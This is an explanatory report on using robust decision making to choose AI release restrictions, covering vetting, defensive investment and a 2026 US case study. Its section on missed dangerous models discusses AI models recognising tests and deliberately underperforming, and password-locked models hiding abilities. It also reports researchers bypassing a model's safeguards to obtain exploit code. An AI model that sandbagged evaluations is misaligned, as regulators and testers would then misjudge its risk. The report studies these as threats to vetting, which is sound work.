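# Robust decision making methods for choosing AI release restrictions under deep uncertainty

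## The release decision and the meaning of deep uncertainty

Robust decision making is a method for comparing policies when decision makers cannot agree on how likely the possible futures are. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed it in the early 2000s, and analysts have used it and several related methods mainly on problems such as water supply and climate policy. Governments face the same kind of choice with artificial intelligence, because they must decide whether to restrict the release of powerful models without knowing how quickly the models will improve, how quickly similar ones will spread, or how much harm and good will follow.

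Here, a model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer produces by training on data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. "Release" covers several ways of letting other people use the model, which differ mostly in how far the developer can reverse them. With hosted access, the file stays on the developer's servers and users send requests to it, so the developer can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Staged access starts with a chosen group and widens later. If the first group consists of people who defend software, hospitals or power grids, the time before everyone else gets the model is called a defender-first window. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for download. Users can then run it unobserved on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the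 copies.

Unless a government steps in, the developer chooses among these options. The government chooses the conditions under which developers make that decision. It can create a vetting regime, in which officials or their contractors test a model before release, with or without the power to block it. It can pay for defenses, such as patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, that reduce the harm from misuse regardless of who holds the model. It can also do both, or take no action and leave release to developers under existing law. "The government" here is shorthand for ministers, legislators and agencies who answer to different people and want different things. Their authority does not reach every developer, and an attacker who cannot get one model may find a substitute in a rival's release, a stolen copy or an independent effort abroad.

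### Risk, ignorance and deep uncertainty

A roulette player faces ordinary risk. The player knows how the wheel works, what the odds are and what each bet pays. The only unknown is the result of the next spin.

Not knowing a single quantity is different from deep uncertainty, and is often manageable. Suppose officials agree on how a release would lead to harm and how bad the harm would be, and the only thing they don't know is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in a downloadable one. They can run the calculation with a lag of three months, then eighteen, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, they can pay someone to measure the lag.

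*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects actions to outcomes, the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in that model, or the value of the outcomes. RAND's current page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uses the same three-part definition.

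Officials deciding whether to restrict an AI model's release can disagree about cause and effect, timing and values all at once. One official may think that an AI model with expert knowledge of viruses would let many more people obtain a weapon, while another thinks that laboratory skill and materials are the real obstacle and that the AI model does little to reduce it. They disagree about what analysts call the model, meaning the account of cause and effect. Officials who share that account may still differ on how soon a dangerous capability will arrive. Those who agree on both may differ on how to weigh a small chance of mass death against a near-certain delay to useful medicines, or against leaving a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies.

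Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, dated the first documented use of "deep uncertainty" to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider's testimony to the US Senate in October 2003. However, Lempert had already used the phrase in a 2002 article, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) quote in *Tough enough?*. Many writers trace the idea back further, to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Cooke objects that they overlook how Knight went on to equate these with objective and subjective probability, the second of which nobody in 1921 had a sound way to measure. Knight is therefore a poor authority for the view that some uncertainties cannot be given probabilities at all, and anyone who holds that view has to argue for it.

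### Why the standard method stalls

The standard method is to predict and then act. The analyst lists the strategies and the possible futures, gives each outcome a value, weights the values by the probabilities of the futures, and picks the strategy with the highest weighted average, or expected value. Lempert and colleagues grant that when the method's assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent way to decide.

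Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous future in which people misuse a newly released model on a large scale has probability *p*. Vetting the model would prevent 90 units of damage in that future and none in any other, but the delay would cause 10 units of harm in every future. The expected gain from vetting is then 90*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* exceeds 10/90, or about 11%. This calculation can't settle the decision if analysts can't tell whether *p* is above or below that threshold.

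An adviser who puts the probability of danger at 5% will oppose vetting, and one who puts it at 30% will support it. Advisers can also disagree about the effects of vetting. A third adviser expects a substitute within weeks, so that vetting averts only 15 units of harm and is justified only if the probability of danger exceeds 10/15, or 67%. A fourth thinks the delay does 40 units of harm because sick people are waiting for what the model could help discover, which puts the threshold at 44%. The last two could accept the 30% estimate and still vote against the policy.

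Climate economists have struggled with deep uncertainty for decades. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, plot twenty published probability distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. All come from respectable research groups, yet they differ significantly. Heal and Millner advise against naively averaging them, because the underlying models share data and equations and so are not independent. Polls are easier to combine because election forecasters can weight each one by its track record. Economists also disagree about values. Heal and Millner note that William Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at about $20 or less, while Nicholas Stern put it above $200. Much of the gap came from how heavily each discounted the future, and either economist's estimate would have moved towards the other's if he had used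 the other's assumptions.

Officials deciding on an AI release have no settled physics from which to predict its effects, and no long record of comparable releases against which to check a forecaster's accuracy.

Deep uncertainty also creates a political difficulty. Lempert and colleagues expected the parties to a contested decision to choose whatever subjective probabilities best supported the position they already held. In AI, a company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to judge open weights dangerous, while a company that publishes weights has a commercial reason to judge them safe, and no body of evidence forces either to change its view. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on prediction under such conditions can often undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions.

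### Testing strategies first

Analysts can instead reverse the order of work, starting from a strategy somebody might adopt and searching for futures in which it would fail. In Lempert and colleagues' version, a computer does the searching, and the case for a strategy grows stronger the harder it is to find a plausible future in which it fails. They look for a robust strategy, one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the best strategy for a single forecast.

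*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates the difference with a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. An analyst who predicted first would commission a detailed forecast of the regional climate and then plan around it. The analysts in the study instead started with the existing reservoirs and a target of a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year. They worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss that target, which divided all possible climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough. Climate scientists then only had to estimate how likely the dry group was, which they can do with more confidence than they can forecast rainfall in detail.

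Helgeson describes the drawbacks of this simplification. "Too dry" lumps a slight shortfall together with a disaster. The threshold for "too dry" is also based on the policy the analysis started with, and may be wrong for judging a new reservoir.

To apply the method to release, analysts would start with a specific rule, such as holding every new frontier model for sixty days of testing (the figure is invented). They would then look for conditions under which the rule would fail. A comparable open-weight model might appear on day twenty, the testers might miss the dangerous capability, or defenders might make no use of the sixty days. Experts who could never agree on a general forecast of AI progress might still offer useful judgments about whether a rival is two months behind.

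### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of personal belief, think that all this evades a duty to state probabilities. Their case rests on a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Heal and Millner summarise it, a person whose choices satisfy certain basic axioms, none of which mentions probability, should act as if maximising expected value under some set of subjective probabilities. Cooke describes how to measure these probabilities. Suppose someone prefers a bet that pays $10,000 if France wins the football World Cup to one that pays the same if the United States wins. That person thinks France is more likely to win, and enough consistent choices of this kind determine a probability for every event. On this view, a minister who orders vetting in the invented example is acting as if *p* were above 11%, even without ever having estimated it, and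 it would be better to state the number and let others examine it. The philosopher John Broome, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, gives much the same advice on climate policy: "do your best with probabilities and values."

Cooke is harsher, arguing that "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for not quantifying, and that words are a poor substitute for numbers because nobody can use them to reason through a chain of claims. He gives the example of six claims that are each 80% likely. The probability that all six are true can be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related. The argument for restricting a release is also a chain of claims: the model adds a dangerous capability, someone would use it, testers would catch it, and no substitute is available. An official who is "highly confident" of each claim may not be justified in being confident that all four are true.

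Yet Cooke concedes that subjective probability belongs to an individual. People with different beliefs converge if they observe the same events together for long enough and certain mathematical conditions hold, but without that process their differences are unavoidable. Savage's theorem therefore requires an individual minister to be consistent, but it does not settle whose probabilities a cabinet, a legislature and an industry should use.

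Lempert and colleagues respond by considering probabilities at the end of the analysis instead of the start, an approach they call "consistent with Bayesian theory but inverting Bayesian practice." Analysts first narrow the choice to a promising strategy and its best rival. They then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before a decision maker should switch to the rival. In the invented example, two advisers who put *p* at 20% and 60% don't need to agree on a value, because both estimates are above the 11% threshold and so support the same choice.

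Their own demonstration concerned global sustainable development. The policy under test allowed no rise in pollution per unit of output, but relaxed that limit whenever the annual cost passed 1% of GDP. They ran it through 2,278 futures and measured its regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy available there. Regret was high in 51 futures. In those, the best rival was a policy that enforced a looser limit whatever it cost. If each of the 51 is φ times as likely as each of the other 2,227, the expected regret of either policy is

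(2,227 × *average regret in the other futures* + φ × 51 × *average regret in the 51*) / (2,227 + φ × 51).

The two policies came out equal when φ was nearly 10, which gives the 51 futures a combined probability of 510/2,737, or about 19%. So a decision maker needed to judge only whether the chance of being in one of those futures was above or below about 19%. When the researchers allowed for a sudden advance in clean technology, φ fell to about 5, and the threshold, calculated the same way, fell to near 12%.

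This procedure still uses probabilities. The calculation treats all futures within each group as equally likely, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge. Mogensen and Thorstad make a more general argument. To say that one strategy succeeds across "more" futures than another, an analyst must measure the size of a set of futures, and that measure behaves much like a uniform probability distribution. They suspect that such comparisons rely on probability implicitly, and they find this objection hard to avoid for robustness across futures.

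This criticism affects some results more than others. A finding that vetting works in 80% of simulated futures depends on which futures the analyst chose to simulate, and it means little unless the analyst defends that choice. The figure of ten to one has the same weakness, because it would change if the computer had drawn more futures from the bad region. A threshold for the whole group is more robust, since the number of draws cancels out and only the average regrets within each group matter. Odds are most useful in this form to a government deciding on release, but they don't resolve the other disagreements. The advisers with thresholds of 11%, 44% and 67% differ about causes and values, and an analyst can only show each of them the threshold that follows from their own view.

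### What nobody can undo

Releasing an AI model and restricting it both have some permanent consequences, and a single expected value can easily hide that permanence.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody knows how many copies exist, and there is no legal way to retrieve them all. If someone discovers a dangerous use a year later, the only remaining remedy is to defend against it. Hosted access is easier to reverse, but it can't be reversed completely. The developer can switch the model off, but users keep whatever they have already made with it, including attack code, and a competitor may have trained another model on its answers.

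Time lost to a delayed release also cannot be recovered. If a government holds a model for six months and then finds it harmless, it can release the model the next day, but it cannot undo the delay for a patient who needed a drug sooner or an engineer who would have used the model to find a flaw before an attacker did. If a rival releases an equivalent model in the meantime, the delay will have harmed the public while giving it little protection.

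The two losses build up differently. Publication is a single step, whereas the losses from delay accumulate daily and the government can stop them at any point. Waiting therefore keeps a choice open, but the losses grow in the meantime. Economists have studied such situations since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, wrote the papers that Heal and Millner credit with showing how uncertainty, learning and irreversibility together make it valuable to keep an option open. If nobody tests the model or prepares a defence during a pause, the government uses up time without becoming better informed.

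### The methods available

Several methods suit a choice with these features. Minimax regret and related rules rank strategies by how badly each could turn out, without using probabilities. A model of access estimates who would still obtain a comparable capability if a government withheld a particular model. Robust decision making tests strategies against thousands of futures to find the conditions under which each one fails. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computation for better decisions rather than better predictions. Real options analysis estimates the value of waiting, which helps show when the benefits of a delay outweigh its drawbacks. Worst-case regulation looks for limits on deployment that remain acceptable even if the least favourable assumptions are true. Trigger-based planning settles in advance which observations should lead a government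 to tighten or loosen its rules.

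## What vetting, defensive investment and inaction each do

Analysts can't use any of these methods until they have decided how each strategy changes the chance of harm. Anyone who wants to misuse a model has to get a capable enough one and then succeed against a target. Vetting is meant to make the first step harder, and defensive investment the second. If governments do nothing, developers, their customers and the courts have to deal with both. Governments can also combine the options, as the United States did in 2026.

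### The American vetting regime

The White House first drafted an executive order to ask developers for 90 days of access to new models before publication. It dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, and on June 2 President Trump signed a version that shortened the request to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

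Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials help choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

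The classified test measures only hacking, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biological viruses but modest hacking skill could fall outside the scheme. The trusted partners also receive the model only after the government's 30 days of testing, which leaves defenders less time to prepare if a rival is about to release an equivalent model.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed to other possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models would also attract attackers.

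Ten days after the order, the government turned to a compulsory power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that were using it to secure software. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

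The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. One of the models it tried was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern to check that judgement against.

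A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved its return on June 26. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The public had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and people doing defensive security work had been without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

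The episode is mixed evidence about vetting. It confirmed that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours. But an export control was a poor legal tool for the problem, because it keeps out foreigners and an American could have used the Amazon method just as easily. Testing before release was not conclusive either. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Officials still heard of a new bypass within three days. Anthropic argued that if recalling models over such narrow flaws became the standard, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company nevertheless supports a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent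 process.

At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight has a strong reason to volunteer.

### Secret rules and open weights

On August 3 an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. By August 13 the White House was planning instead to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to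 PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), which relayed a report in WIRED.

The reason for the exemption was that open models were less capable than the best American closed ones. But testing before release matters most for open weights, because officials cannot have them withdrawn later, whereas they did have Anthropic's hosted models withdrawn in June.

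The reported revision could close much of that gap, depending on what "frontier-level" means. If it means a fixed level of hacking ability, an open model would come under review when it reached that level, even if closed models were far ahead by then. If it means parity with the best current model, an open model could reach a dangerous level and never come under review because it still trailed the best models. A voluntary American scheme also has little influence over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

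Outsiders cannot check which version the government adopted. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. The government replied on October 30 that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. According to a blog post, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the index of those records lists a seven-page framework dated July 31. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules, since open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The secrecy also makes the regime hard to analyse, because outsiders cannot test how a rule would perform without knowing when it applies.

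On September 29 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a further voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models in training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. By December 4 the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

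### Proposals in Congress and powers in Europe

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these arrangements with statutes. In July two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, put forward the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. It would also set uniform national rules to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since produced a revised version.

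Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three was law as of early December.

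When testers fall behind, an untested model goes out on schedule if the regulator only has the power to block releases, but waits if the developer needs approval. A government that expects a long testing queue is therefore choosing whether to risk letting harmful models out or holding safe ones back by default.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models do not need the European Commission's permission before release, but the Commission can intervene. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or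 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act frees open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Europe therefore never made the general exception for open weights that the White House reportedly made in early August. An order to recall an open-weight model could stop European companies from offering it, but existing copies would keep working.

### Missing a dangerous model, or holding back a safe one

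Testers can pass a dangerous model, which is a miss, or hold back a safe one, which is a false alarm. Suppose they test 200 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Testers then stop 18 dangerous models and miss 2. They also stop 18 safe models, so half of the models they hold back are harmless. A stricter test might catch one of the two missed models, but it would hold back more safe ones.

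Now suppose that half of the dangerous models can tell a test from ordinary use and underperform on the test. The test catches 9 of the other 10, so 11 dangerous models pass instead of 2. About 6.4% of the models that pass are now dangerous (11 in 173), up from 1.2% (2 in 164), while the number of false alarms has not changed. Making the test stricter hardly helps, because a model that does badly on purpose gives testers little to detect.

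Models have been able to recognise tests for some time. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Those models are now well behind the frontier. Recognising a test is a problem only if the model also behaves differently as a result, which the experiment did not measure.

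Testers with enough access can uncover abilities that a model hides. Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples of the task often restored the ability without the password. A government tester could try the same on a new model, but only if the developer let the tester retrain it. The June order offers "access" without specifying what kind.

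False alarms cost the developer sales, in addition to the losses from delay. They are also hard to prove, because a restricted model causes no attacks whether it is safe or dangerous. Supporters of the June withdrawal can always argue that it prevented an attack.

### Paying for defence

The June order also provided for defensive investment. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and decide which patches to distribute first. Other agencies were to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the covered models where appropriate.

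The programme's funding is less clear. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. A government comparing this programme with other strategies would need to specify its budget, because the number of hospitals protected would depend heavily on how well the clearinghouse was funded.

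AI has made the early stages of the work cheap. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and fix flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. An average task cost about $152, and a patch took about 45 minutes. Models are much better now, so defenders can probably do more than these figures suggest.

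A software patch protects people only once they install it, which can take far longer than writing it. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to disrupt at least a third of England's hospital trusts, according to the National Audit Office, because many organisations had not updated their machines. Thirty days of early access would help a large software company that can update its users' machines automatically, but it might do nothing for a rural hospital with old equipment and one technician.

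Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Faster discovery of flaws by defenders can therefore raise the risk for organisations that are slow to update, unless some of the money is spent on installing patches.

One defence in biology is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that a company notices when a customer asks for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to still work. This is encouraging for an inexpensive fix, but the researchers relied on computer predictions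 to judge which versions would work, and screening can't stop orders placed with companies that don't screen.

Most defensive spending is useful even if the dangerous model never appears. A hospital, for example, would still have better software. The exception is giving defenders early access to the model. This increases the number of people who could leak, lose or misuse it, and the government cannot reverse a theft of the weights.

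### The adaptation buffer

How much defenders can finish depends on how long they have. The first model with a new capability is so expensive that only a few companies can build one. The cost of matching it then falls, and before long many others can do so, including some who publish their weights. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the interval between these two points an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the same interval as the open-weight lag, viewed as time for building defences.

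Toner argues that a government trying to hold back a capability permanently would have to control more and more people as the capability got cheaper, using increasingly intrusive measures. It would do better to assume that the capability will spread and use the time before it does to prepare. Officials can use the best closed models as a warning of roughly what downloadable models will be able to do later, so when a closed model can do something alarming, they can start work on the relevant defences.

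Vetting is useful here even if it blocks no release, because testers would be the ones to notice the alarming capability. Their findings have to reach people who can act on them, such as a hospital's software supplier, who needs to know which kinds of attack are about to become easy. A classified benchmark could keep that information from them. Toner's argument also depends on the length of the buffer, which researchers can estimate from past releases but no government controls. If the buffer is shorter than the time needed to update hospitals' software or develop a vaccine, people will be exposed until that work is finished.

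### Leaving release to developers

Existing laws still apply if policymakers take no action. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid being blamed for a disaster.

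The first argument for stopping there is that restrictions take useful capabilities away from users, including defenders. Anthropic pointed out that the abilities behind the June directive were widely available and that security workers relied on them every day. Open weights also have benefits that hosted access lacks. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and independent researchers can examine how it works without the developer's permission.

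Restrictions can also entrench the companies that are best at dealing with government. A large developer can assign staff to work with official testers for a month, while a small one may run out of money in that time. If three or four firms control the only approved models, customers have less choice, and a single flaw can affect more people. Officials can misuse the power to block a release, for instance to punish a company that has criticised them.

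Supporters of open release add that a model's risk should be compared with that of the tools attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference the model's marginal risk. They found that much of the research on misuse had not measured it. By their standard, an analyst who shows that a model can explain how to make a pathogen must also show that people could not learn the same thing from a search engine, and that existing defences would fail to stop them.

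The main reply is that much of the damage from a release can fall on people other than the developer. A hospital that suffers an attack, for example, may have no contract with the developer whose model the attacker used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn the developer 50 units and cost it 5 in expected lawsuits and lost reputation, while outsiders would suffer 80 in expected damage. The developer would gain 45 from the release, but society as a whole would lose 35. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that withholds its model may lose the 50 to a rival without preventing the damage.

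Better liability law could shift some of that cost back to the developer. But victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the damage from an engineered epidemic would exceed any company's assets. The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act concerns unintended actions by models, so it might not cover a criminal's deliberate use of one.

The reply has its own weakness, because benefits also spill over to outsiders. Someone who downloads a free model and uses it to fix a widely used program helps millions of people and pays the developer nothing. If the outsiders in the invented example also gained 60 units, release would leave society 25 units better off. Outside harm therefore justifies restriction only if the marginal risk is large enough to outweigh the outside benefits.

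### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for relying on defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they contrast resilience (preparing society to limit and absorb harm) with nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI). They think nonproliferation is very hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and costs keep falling. They also think it is brittle, because if safety depends on keeping a capability among a few companies, one theft or foreign release can defeat the policy, and a society that has relied on it will have built few other defences.

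Critics of vetting doubt that a model can be the right place to stop misuse, so they think officials who focus on vetting models are misdirecting their effort. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Spam filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud because they check the sender's address and the link.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for keeping advanced chips and the weights of the most dangerous models away from rogue actors, much as governments guard the material for nuclear weapons. Their case rests on areas where attackers have a lasting advantage. A pathogen can spread in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Infrastructure operators may leave known flaws unpatched for years. In such areas, planning to build resilience later gives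 no protection now, and a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Restriction can be worthwhile even if it is temporary or imperfect, because it reduces the number of groups that might use the capability.

Neither side's best examples refute the other side's position. Spam filters work because a failure does little harm and the filter can learn from it, which is not true of a pandemic. Nuclear material is scarce, heavy and detectable, whereas anyone can copy model weights in minutes. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore strongest for models that only a few companies hold, and it becomes much weaker once somebody publishes an equivalent model.

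Restriction looks more valuable for biological capabilities than for most hacking capabilities, because software defenders can use the same models to fix flaws and send the fix to millions of machines. That conclusion depends on how much a model helps someone make a pathogen and on whether software owners install their patches. It also makes the American framework of 2026 look oddly targeted, since its threshold for review is based only on hacking capabilities.

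A government can also restrict a release first and build defenses in the meantime. The June order is an attempt to do this with trusted partners. Doing both costs more than doing either alone, but the extra money is well spent if the delay gives defenders time they would not otherwise have had and they use it.

| Option | Main costs | What a government can reverse | Dependence on open-weight spread |
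|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Staff and computing; some delay; developers may decline | It can drop the scheme at any time; the lost days are gone | High: testing misses open models outside the scheme, though it can still give early warning |
| Testing with power to block | As above, plus lost benefits from false alarms and an advantage for large firms | It can lift a block in a day, but cannot recover the time | Very high: a block achieves little once an equivalent is downloadable |
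| Early access for defenders | Screening partners; risk of leaks; later access for everyone else | It can end access to a hosted model, but not undo a theft | High: the head start ends when attackers get an equivalent |
| Patching, DNA screening and other hardening | Public money, much of it for installation | It can stop spending; completed work keeps its value | Low for whether it works, high for how soon it must be ready |
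| Testing combined with hardening | The sum of both | As for each part | Moderate: the hardening remains useful after the restriction fails |
| No action | Little public spending; outsiders bear the harm from misuse | It can restrict hosted models later, but cannot recall published weights | Little direct effect on the policy, but faster spread means more exposure without new defences |

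## How uncertain capability growth, open-weight spread and defence are

The benefits of vetting and defensive investment depend on how fast the best models improve, how soon downloadable models catch up with them, and how much time defenders need. Analysts who can't agree on probabilities for these quantities can still give each one a range. They need a reason for each end of the range, because a range that is too narrow makes a fragile policy look safe, while a range with no limits makes every policy fail in at least one scenario.

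A statistical confidence interval is rarely wide enough to capture the uncertainty in capability growth. *Machine Learning Trends*, a page by the research group Epoch AI last updated in December 2025, puts growth in the group's main capability measure at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. That interval covers the error in fitting a line to past scores, but it holds only if the trend continues, which is what officials are unsure about.

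### Capability growth

This report measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If developers exhausted the gains from reasoning, growth might fall back to about 6 points a year, so that rate is a defensible low estimate.

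The recent evidence points the other way. Epoch reported in its November 11, 2026 newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the earlier trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. OpenAI's o3 model scored 147 in April 2025. Growth of 14 points a year from there would have given a score of about 169 when Fable 5.2 came out, so by this rough calculation the model arrived four months early. Two models above the trend don't establish a new one, particularly when the scores are imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for one early reasoning model, o1-mini, is 133 to 138, which is equivalent to more than four months' progress. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote on December 5 that neither Epoch's index nor their own shows a break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och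 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The cause of any speed-up matters as much as its size. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch, 2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four and attributed this to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, argues that each leading company has sped up only once. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. If that is right, the speed-up may be a one-off. Others credit AI agents that help write the next model, in which case progress could keep accelerating.

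METR saw evidence that might help settle this, but outsiders can't examine most of it. Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR's own tests also face a problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

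*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) cites a useful figure for the high end from the Anthropic assessment, a trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. That is about double Epoch's figure, although the scales may not match. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's index.

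### What pretraining loss adds

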